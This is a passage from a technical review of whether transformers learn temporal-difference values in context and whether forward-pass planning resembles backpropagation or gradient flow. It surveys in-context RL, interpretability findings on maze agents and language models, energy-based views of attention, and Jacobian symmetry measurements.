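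No other fixed loss would turn the example into gradient descent. Raising V(B) by 1 increases the next change in V(A) by 0.4, while raising V(A) has no effect on the next change in V(B). If both changes came from the gradient of one smooth loss, these two effects would be equal, because the order of partial derivatives doesn't matter.

*Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (Liu and Olshevsky, 2020) makes this argument in general and also explains why TD works anyway. When the value estimates are linear, the average TD step makes as much progress towards the solution as a gradient step on a certain convex function, though it may point in a different direction. *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies* (2018) proves that TD is exact gradient descent when the policy is reversible. Reversibility requires, among other things, that the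 agent can undo any move, which it can't do on the one-way route from A to C.

### Value estimates, models and planning

A transformer can choose actions from learned values alone, so estimating values is not in itself planning. Planning with a learned model means using experience to predict the outcome of each action, then comparing those outcomes. If C stopped giving reward, an agent with a model of the route could immediately work out that A had lost its value, whereas a TD learner would have to lower its estimate for B before its estimate for A.

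This distinction is less clear when the whole record is in the prompt. If TD learning goes over the same moves many times, with a separate estimate for each state, it approaches the values calculated from a model fitted to those moves, so we can't tell from accurate values which method a transformer used.

Early work focused on getting transformers to act well. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) recorded the full learning histories of ordinary reinforcement learning agents and trained a transformer to predict their next actions. Because the agents improve over the course of these histories, the transformer learns to improve in the same way on new tasks. In 2023, Lee and colleagues introduced decision-pretrained transformers, which instead learn to predict the best action from a record of experience. That record may come from an agent acting at random.

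In theory, a decision-pretrained transformer with unlimited data performs posterior sampling: it draws one plausible version of the task given the evidence and acts as if that version were true. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this on bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards. A posterior sampler should act the same way if the same experience arrives in a different order. Its current choices should also match, on average, the choices it would make after imagining more experience from its own predictions. The trained models consistently failed these tests, even when they earned nearly as much reward as a true posterior sampler.

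Other researchers have studied which algorithms a transformer *could* run. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) shows that one layer of linear attention can carry out the updates of two standard algorithms, one that updates value estimates and one that updates both the values and the policy. When Liang and Lai trained the layer to copy these updates, it learned the structure they had constructed. They also proved that training converges if the layer starts close enough to the solution. An outer program still has to use the updated numbers to choose actions and gather more experience.

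Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, prove a much broader result, that a deep enough transformer can approximate any sufficiently smooth learning algorithm over a fixed number of turns. Such algorithms include posterior sampling, Q-learning (which learns a value for each action) and planning with a learned model. They also compare trained models with candidate algorithms on histories where the candidates would choose differently. This shows which candidate behaves most like the model but, as they acknowledge, does not identify the model's internal computation.

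Researchers can also build planning into the method. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (Son, Lee and Kim, 2025) trains a transformer to predict both actions and their consequences, so that it can simulate outcomes before it acts. This shows that a transformer can learn a usable model of its environment from the prompt, but it doesn't show that transformers trained only to act would plan this way.

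### What small trained agents do

In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) examined the internal workings of such agents. They trained three-layer decision-pretrained transformers on two kinds of maze, a 5-by-5 grid and branching trees, and studied the best of five training runs for each. The prompt contained a record of exploration, followed by the agent's current state. They represented the states in each maze with new random vectors, so the agent could not recognise places from training.

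In a new grid, the agent often went straight to the reward after finding it only once in the record. It took shortcuts in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random choices. Q-learning did worse on the same experience, but it had no earlier mazes to learn from, so this comparison is weak evidence about the agent's method.

Fang and Rajan found little sign of standard value learning. In the grid, a linear decoder could read the value of the current state, but it read the straight-line distance to the goal more accurately. In the trees, it could read values only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide the agent through the maze.

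They also tested whether the agent traced a route when it chose a move. Records of places near the agent and near the goal influenced its choice, but those in between had little or no effect. The agent still chose correctly when the researchers stopped the current state from attending to the intermediate places.

The agent seems to use a different shortcut in each kind of maze. In the grid, it locates itself and the goal, calculates the angle between them and moves in that direction. In the trees, moving up to the parent is best in most of the 127 states, and only the six states on the path from the root to the reward require moving down. The agent appears to mark the records on this path in advance. It then checks whether any marked record involves its current state and moves up if none does.

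Interventions support the last step. Restricting the agent's final layer to records of its current state that lay on the path did not affect its choice, but restricting it to those off the path made the choice worse. The evidence for how the marks get there is weaker, since it comes from decoding and attention patterns.

Fang and Rajan conclude that the agent uses neither value learning nor model-based planning. Their experiments make it unlikely that the agent traces a route at the moment of choice. But in their account of the trees, the transformer links moves together, working backward from the reward, and stores the result for later use. This is close to planning by pre-caching, and it also resembles a value backup that passes back a yes-or-no mark instead of a number.

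The contrast with Wang and colleagues' transformer suggests that the training task strongly affects what a model learns to do. Their transformer had to estimate values from tokens that already contained each state, its successor and the reward, and it learned TD. Fang and Rajan's agents had to name the best action in mazes with a regular structure, and they learned to exploit that structure.

### What researchers have tested in language models

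Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for TD errors in Llama 3 70B. In their simplest task, the model made two left-or-right choices and received a reward only after the second. It often learned the best choices over 30 attempts, the first seven of which were random. Q-learning described its choices somewhat better than a version that used only immediate rewards. The 8-billion-parameter model did no better than chance.

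The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Llama's hidden states and found a feature whose activity correlated at 0.58 with the TD error of a fitted Q-learning model. Switching off this feature alone made Llama perform significantly worse. In a grid task, Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning agents better when the prompt showed the agents' true rewards than when it showed random ones. Switching off four features that tracked the TD error made these predictions less accurate, while switching off the features least correlated with it had little effect.

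This is causal evidence that Llama uses something related to TD errors, but weaker evidence that it runs TD learning. A correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation, and the researchers picked the best match from many features in 80 layers. The features with the lowest correlations are also a weak control, since some may hardly be active. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge they don't know which circuit produces the signal or whether other models have it.

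Rewards in the prompt seem to matter much less in more realistic tasks. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave language models their own earlier attempts at programming problems, each with a score. The models improved, but almost as much when the researchers reversed, randomised or removed the scores. In a test of six models with fixed sets of attempts, only 14 of 360 model-problem pairs improved more with true scores than with either random or reversed scores. Another 133 improved regardless of the scores, and the rest did not improve. Seeing an attempt made a model more likely to repeat it, and this effect was larger for the worst attempt than for the best.

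These results don't contradict the Llama study. Llama needed the reward to determine whether left or right was better, whereas a model that can program can judge code without a score. But the results mean that improvement over repeated attempts is not enough to show that a language model learns from rewards.

Language models may also represent value without having learned it from the prompt. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's hidden state whether it would solve a problem, and found that the probes could do this using under 1% of the state's entries. Zeroing the most important 1% of entries in one early layer cut a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics from 75.2% to 37.0%, while zeroing random entries had almost no effect. Xu et al. call this evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen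 entries may be unusually large ones that the model needs for many purposes.

In *Represented but Not Used* (2026), Luo, Pan and colleagues studied three language models navigating a grid while seeing only adjacent cells. In 34 to 58% of the states they evaluated, a linear probe identified the best move but the model preferred a worse one. The reverse happened in under 2%. On a simulated shopping site, the probe was right and the model wrong in 40 to 44% of cases.

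The researchers conclude that the models represent the values of their actions but often fail to use them. However, the comparison favours the probe because, unlike the models, it was trained on the correct values from 1,200 maps. The probe may therefore have computed some of the values itself.

Steering the models by pushing the hidden state in the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects on their choices. Luo and colleagues then estimated how hidden states normally change when the values of the available actions change. Steering along that direction influenced choices more reliably, especially in later layers. When they used the probe to choose which action to favour, steering raised Qwen2.5-32B's average shopping score from 0.358 to 0.452. Value-related directions can therefore affect what a language model does, but the experiment doesn't show how the model would calculate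 those values, or that it would use TD learning.

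## Whether planning in a forward pass resembles backpropagation or gradient flow

For some problems, planning and backpropagation are the same calculation. *Neural ODEs as Feedback Policies for Nonlinear Optimal Control* (2022) traces backpropagation to work on control problems in the early 1960s, before neural network researchers popularised it in 1986. A circuit that works backward from a goal might therefore be doing something similar to backpropagation, depending on what information it carries.

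### Choosing actions with derivatives

Suppose a controller takes two actions, u₁ and u₂, and has to bring its final state, x₂, to 10. The first action sets x₁ = u₁ and the second sets x₂ = 2x₁ + u₂. The loss is (x₂ − 10)². If both actions are 1, x₂ is 3 and the loss is 49.

Working back from the end, we find that the cost changes at a rate of 2 × (3 − 10) = −14 per unit of x₂, and so also −14 per unit of u₂. Each unit of x₁ adds two units to x₂, so the rate is −28 per unit of x₁ and of u₁. Moving both actions against these derivatives with a step size of 0.1 gives u₁ = 3.8 and u₂ = 2.4, which brings x₂ to exactly 10.

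Training a network is the same kind of problem, with layers in place of time steps and weights in place of actions. In *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) derive backpropagation by minimising the loss subject to the equations that link each layer to the next, with a multiplier attached to each equation. Solving for the multipliers gives a recursion from the last layer to the first. Apart from their sign, the multipliers are the derivatives that backpropagation passes backward through the layers.

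Control theory also connects these derivatives with values. The cost-to-go is the cost a controller will incur from a given state onwards. Dynamic programming calculates the lowest cost-to-go for every possible state, and *Optimal Control Theoretic Neural Optimizer* (2025) shows that backpropagation is an approximate form of dynamic programming. Backpropagation finds only the slope of the cost-to-go, and only at the states the forward pass visited. In the example, the cost-to-go from x₁ is (2x₁ + 1 − 10)² if u₂ stays at 1, and its slope at x₁ = 1 is −28. This slope is enough to improve the current plan a little, but not to choose the best action after a very different first move.

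### Differentiating a value

Backpropagation can also return a plan directly. Suppose an agent chooses between two endings with rewards of 1 and 3. The ordinary value of this choice is the larger reward, 3. A soft value replaces the maximum with a smooth function:

log(e¹ + e³) ≈ 3.13

Its derivative with respect to the second reward is e³ / (e¹ + e³) ≈ 0.88. This is also the probability that an agent picks the second ending if it chooses endings with probability proportional to the exponential of their rewards.

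The same holds over several steps. Suppose the agent first chooses between A, which leads to these two endings, and B, which leads to a single ending with a reward of 2. The soft value at the start is log(e^3.13 + e²) ≈ 3.41, and its derivative with respect to the value of A is 0.76. By the chain rule, its derivative with respect to the reward of 3 is 0.76 × 0.88 ≈ 0.67, which is also the probability that the agent takes the whole path to that ending.

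*Differentiable Dynamic Programming for Structured Prediction and Attention* (Mensch and Blondel, 2018) proves this for any problem that amounts to finding the best path through a graph without loops. The derivative for each edge is the probability that the path uses it. With less smoothing, the probabilities concentrate on the best path. In the two-ending example, halving the smoothing raises that path's probability from 0.88 to 0.98.

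Eisner (2016) shows the same for grammars in *Inside-Outside and Forward-Backward Algorithms Are Just Backprop*. The inside algorithm adds up the weights of all the ways to parse a sentence. Differentiating the logarithm of this total gives the expected number of times each grammar rule occurs in a parse, and takes only a constant factor longer than computing the total.

In the example with A and B, the value calculation is the forward pass, but it starts at the endings and works back to the first choice. Backpropagation then runs from the first choice to the endings. Eisner describes a similar reversal for sequences, where differentiating an algorithm that runs from the end to the beginning yields the quantities that an ordinary forward algorithm computes. A circuit that works back from a goal could therefore be calculating values without computing any derivatives.

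### Comparing backpropagation with the circuits

The table compares backpropagation in training with three planning circuits that researchers have found.

| | Backpropagation | Path-finding transformer | Rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Leela |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the signal carries | Derivatives of a loss | Nodes on the path | A candidate word | Information about a later move |
| Order in the plan or text | Later positions to earlier ones | Goal to start | Planned word to the words before it | Later move to present move |
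| Order of the layers | Last to first | Early to late | Early to late | Early to late |
| What it needs from earlier computation | Stored activations and the same weights, transposed | Edges in the hidden states | Features at the newline | State of the later move's target square |
| What it changes | Weights | Hidden states | Hidden states, and through them the words | Hidden states, and through them the move |

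The need for transposed weights comes from the chain rule. *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding* (2026) writes the recursion for a network with weight matrices W and activation function σ as

δᵢ = Wᵢ₊₁ᵀ [σ′(Wᵢ₊₁hᵢ) × δᵢ₊₁]

where δᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the hidden state hᵢ, and × multiplies matching entries. The same matrix that carried hᵢ forward carries the derivative back, with its rows and columns exchanged, and the slope σ′ depends on the stored hidden state. To do this within a forward pass, a transformer would need copies of its early weights in later layers, or some other way to calculate the same products.

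The path-finding transformer comes closest to resembling backpropagation. A matrix M can represent the edges of its tree by mapping each node to its children. In the tree A→B, A→C, B→D and C→E, multiplying by M leads from A to B and C, then to D and E. Backpropagation through these two steps from the goal E would multiply by the transpose Mᵀ, which leads from E to C and then to A. The model's deduction heads produce this same sequence.

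On such a simple problem, the derivative and the chain of nodes contain the same information. But there is no sign that the model first runs the forward calculation from A that backpropagation would differentiate. The model's heads look up each parent among the edges in the prompt, which doesn't require reusing the weights of an earlier layer. Backward chaining is therefore a simpler description of the circuit.

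A goal also differs from the derivative of a loss when the model is already on course to reach the goal. In the control example, all derivatives become zero once x₂ reaches 10, although the goal is still 10. A "rabbit" feature has to stay available in Haiku even if the line is leading perfectly to "rabbit", because later words still have to fit it. Derivatives of a *value* don't disappear this way, so this comparison counts against an error signal more than against every use of derivatives.

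Another difference is that derivatives travel from later positions in the text to earlier ones during training. Information can't travel that way in a language model's forward pass, because causal attention reads only from earlier positions. Haiku works backward only in the sense that it chooses the end of the line before the rest.

Leela's attention heads can carry information from a later move to the present one, but no experiment has shown that this information measures how much a small change in the present move would improve the position. The Sokoban network has something more like an error signal, because negative values travel back from an obstacle and erase the last steps of a path. But Taufeeque and colleagues' experiments don't show that the size of these values matches the derivative of any loss function.

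To count as backpropagation, a circuit must have a signal that equals the derivatives, and researchers have not found one in these planning circuits. Some of the other differences in the table matter less. Changing activations instead of weights doesn't rule out backpropagation, since the controller also changes actions rather than weights. An explicit reverse pass isn't essential either. *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding* shows that the multipliers at a solution of the constrained problem satisfy the same recursion as the derivatives in backpropagation, so a method that reaches the solution in another way would still find the derivatives.

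### Residual layers as steps of a flow

Gradient flow is a more natural comparison in one respect, because it runs in the same direction as the forward pass. A transformer layer adds an update to the residual stream. Euler's method for solving a differential equation dx/dt = F(x) has the same form:

x(t + τ) = x(t) + τF(x(t))

It is a gradient flow if F(x) = −∇E(x) for a single function E, which then falls along the whole path.

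In von Oswald and colleagues' regression construction, the layers moved the prediction p from 0 to 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, towards the correct answer of 6. These are Euler steps of size 0.5 along the gradient flow of E(p) = ½(p − 6)². The exact flow would reach 4.66 in the same total time of 1.5, and fifteen steps of size 0.1 would reach 4.76.

Rodríguez Abella and colleagues explain when a residual network approaches a flow as it gets deeper. If the flow's weights are known and bounded and the activation function is smooth, a network with enough layers and small enough updates can approximate the flow as closely as required. This is harder to guarantee when training chooses new weights for each network depth. The proofs then assume either that the weights change smoothly from layer to layer or that training penalizes weights that change too fast. Ordinary language-model training doesn't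 include this penalty.

Some evidence from language models is consistent with this view. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) trained linear maps between models with different numbers of layers and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. The deeper model seems to spread the same kind of computation over more layers, as a numerical method does when it takes smaller steps.

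But most flows are not gradient flows. For example, F(x, y) = (−y, x) moves a point around a circle. No function can decrease all the way around the circle, because the point returns to where it started. If F is the gradient of a smooth function, its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives ∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ, is symmetric. Temporal-difference learning does not meet this condition, so it is not a gradient flow.

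All layers must also descend the same function. If each layer could descend a different one, any update would count as a gradient step. Dherin and colleagues' gradient-descent form was uninformative for this reason.

### Attention that follows an energy

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, identify weights that do make attention a gradient flow. They treat the tokens as points x₁, x₂ and so on that move on a sphere, because normalisation keeps their length fixed, and define the energy

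E = (1/2β) Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(β xᵢ · Vxⱼ)

where V is the value matrix and β sets how sharply attention concentrates. If Q and K are the query and key matrices, attention follows the gradient of E uphill when QᵀK is symmetric and equal to V. It therefore descends −E.

Even then, the result requires an unusual measure of distance. Before the softmax, two tokens pull on each other equally. The softmax divides each token's pulls by that token's own total, so a token with many close neighbours responds less to each of them. An ordinary gradient can't produce these unequal pulls. Geshkovski and colleagues restore the gradient by measuring distance with each token's movement weighted by its total. Without the division by totals, attention is a gradient flow in the ordinary sense.

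This energy has little to do with planning. When V is the identity matrix, it is highest when all tokens are at the same point. In simulations, the tokens quickly form a few clusters, which then merge slowly. Geshkovski and colleagues found similar clustering across the layers of ALBERT, a language model that reuses the same weights in every layer. Their theory leaves out MLPs, and they describe the mathematics of several attention heads as an open problem. Even if a whole language model followed the gradient of this energy, that would explain why its tokens become more alike but not why it chooses "an" before "accountant".

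*Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) extends the theory to several heads and to some asymmetric query–key matrices. The value matrices should still be symmetric.

Other researchers have designed transformers to descend an energy from the start. *Energy Transformer* (Hoover, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that fills in missing parts of an image by applying one block repeatedly to lower an energy. The attention energy is low when each token's query matches the keys of a few other tokens. The MLP also has an energy, which requires it to use the same weights to read from a token and write to it. The network shows that a forward pass can perform a useful task by descending an energy.

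A token affects Hoover and colleagues' energy both through its own query and through its key, which other tokens attend to, so the gradient has two terms. One is ordinary attention with restricted values. The other, which ordinary attention lacks, moves the token towards the queries of the tokens that attend to it. In a language model, those are later tokens, which an earlier position can't attend to. An ordinary language model therefore can't follow the full gradient of such an energy over all its tokens.

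*Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) avoids this problem by giving each token an energy that depends only on itself and the tokens before it. One gradient step produces a form of causal attention in which keys share weights with values, and queries share weights with outputs. *NRGPT* (2025) also defines an energy whose gradient gives a transformer block, so taking repeated gradient steps resembles a forward pass.

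*YuriiFormer* (2026) applies the idea to ordinary attention, which it describes as a gradient step modulated by two learnable transformations. Unless those transformations are restricted, they could turn the step in any direction, including uphill. This description is useful for designing new architectures but is weak evidence about what a trained model does.

### How close trained models come

In *The underlying structures of self-attention*, Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) measured the symmetry of QᵀK in many pretrained transformers. Symmetry was consistently higher in models that read text in both directions, such as BERT, than in models that generate text, such as GPT, Llama 3 and Mistral. They attribute the difference to the training objective. When a model fills in missing words using text from both sides, any two tokens can help to predict each other, which pushes the matrix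 towards symmetry. In next-token prediction, only the earlier token helps to predict the later one. Researchers look for planned rhymes in the text-generating models, which are further from the symmetry condition for gradient flow.

MLPs give more support to the analogy. Each MLP unit has a reader, the direction in the residual stream that activates it, and a writer, the direction it adds to the stream. A simple MLP follows a gradient if every writer is a multiple of its reader. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) trained models with 29 to 405 million parameters. They compared the Jacobians of the trained MLPs with those of versions whose writers they had randomly reassigned to other readers. The trained MLPs' Jacobians were more symmetric than those of any reassigned version.

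In the largest of these models, 83% of writers pointed against their own readers. Such a unit partly cancels the signal that activated it, much as gradient descent reduces an error. In the middle layers, the symmetric part of the update also pushed back along most directions. However, excess symmetry doesn't amount to full symmetry, and these measurements exclude attention and don't show that successive MLPs descend the same function. Oh and colleagues leave open why training produces this opposition.

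In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) calculated the Jacobians of whole layers in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using 1,000 Wikipedia passages. About 98% of the eigenvalues of the average Jacobians were in complex pairs, which represent rotation. A symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues, and so does the Jacobian of gradient descent with a fixed preconditioner. The 98% doesn't measure how strong the rotation is, since a tiny asymmetry can make two nearly equal eigenvalues complex.

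In a second, more informative measurement, Fernando and Guitchounts compared the directions to which a layer is most sensitive with the directions in which it responds most strongly. Their score is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions. In Llama, it rose from about 0.04 in layer 2 to 0.70 in layer 29. This rise is weak evidence that late layers approach a gradient flow, because the residual connection raises the score by copying the input to the output, which is a perfectly symmetric operation. When they subtracted this copying, the score stayed below about 0.20 in every layer.

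Training also made OLMo's layers less symmetric. The score in the middle layers fell from 0.95 at random initialisation to 0.65, partly because untrained layers do little more than copy their input. Together, these results are good evidence against ordinary gradient flow in the residual stream. They don't rule out a flow whose measure of distance changes with the hidden state, as in Geshkovski and colleagues' theory, or a gradient process confined to a few directions.

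### Refinement from layer to layer

Researchers often describe layers as refining a prediction. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (2017) tested this in image classifiers by comparing each block's update F with the gradient of the loss at its input h. For small updates,

L(h + F) ≈ L(h) + F · ∇L(h)

so the loss falls if the cosine between F and the gradient is negative. It was negative for all residual blocks, and especially for the later ones.

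This means that the blocks reduce the loss, which is what training rewards, but not that they follow the gradient. An update 80 degrees from the direction of steepest descent has a cosine of −0.17 with the gradient, and it still reduces the loss a little. The loss also depends on the correct label, which the network doesn't have when it classifies an image.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) treats each layer of a language model as a small refinement of the next-token prediction. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that the top predictions in early layers are mostly very common tokens, which later layers replace with ones that fit the context. This is refinement in the ordinary sense, but gradient descent, retrieval or a series of unrelated operations could each produce it.

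A model can improve a quantity at every layer without computing a gradient. In the path-finding model, the distance between the latest node in the chain and the start falls from two edges to one and then to zero. The model reduces this distance by looking up parents, without calculating how the distance would change if its hidden state changed.

The forgotten puzzles show that Leela doesn't improve steadily even by its own final standard. Sandmann and colleagues also found that its puzzle-solving improved up to 24.8 times as fast per layer in the last layers as in the middle ones. A gradient flow, by contrast, slows down near an ordinary minimum, as the regression model does.

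A plateau followed by rapid change doesn't rule out gradient flow, though. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) describes attention flows that linger near saddle points, where the energy is almost flat, before moving on. The winning move's probability could also fall while some other objective improves. Leela's behaviour is therefore evidence against steady descent on its move-choice error, but descent on another objective remains possible.

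Running layers again is a more direct test. If a block takes a small step towards a better answer, applying it twice should often improve the answer further. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) repeated selected blocks in pretrained language models without changing any weights and found modest but consistent gains in accuracy. This supports the idea that blocks refine an answer, but it doesn't identify what they optimise. Extra passes could also help by letting the model retrieve a fact it missed the first time.

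*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* found some evidence against extended refinement. In the second half of the models it studied, layers did not build on intermediate results from earlier layers. The depth of processing also didn't increase for more complex inputs. If these models had planned by descending an objective, harder problems should have needed more steps, unless every problem already used all the available layers.

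### What would count as a positive result

For a convincing test, researchers would first have to specify an objective independently of the layers' updates. For a couplet, this might be the probability that the line will end in "rabbit" if the model continues from its current hidden state. They would then have to find an error signal in the hidden states that measures how far the objective still falls short and that shrinks as the objective improves.

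Next, they could measure the objective after each layer and compare each update with the true gradient, which they can calculate separately with backpropagation. The updates would have to match the gradient much better than other updates that improve the objective equally, after allowing for a preconditioner fixed in advance. A negative cosine with the loss gradient would not be enough, because any useful update has one. The same objective would also have to account for the updates at several layers and on new prompts.

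The theory should then predict the size of an intervention's effect as well as its direction. With a squared error, doubling the error signal should double the correction. If the hidden state is moved in a direction that raises the loss, the following layers should move it back in proportion to the gradient. Repeating a layer with a smaller step should move the hidden state further along the same curve. Von Oswald and colleagues' trained regression layer came close to this standard, both in its weights and in its behaviour when they applied it repeatedly.

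Testing for backpropagation requires cases in which the goal stays the same but the derivatives change. If the control example used x₂ = 4x₁ + u₂ instead of 2x₁ + u₂, the goal would still be 10, but the derivative for the first action would be four times the derivative for the second instead of twice. In a circuit that plans by backpropagation, the ratio between the signals for the two actions should also change from 2 to 4, and altering one signal should change the corresponding action by the predicted amount. A circuit that carries only the goal would not show this change in ratio.
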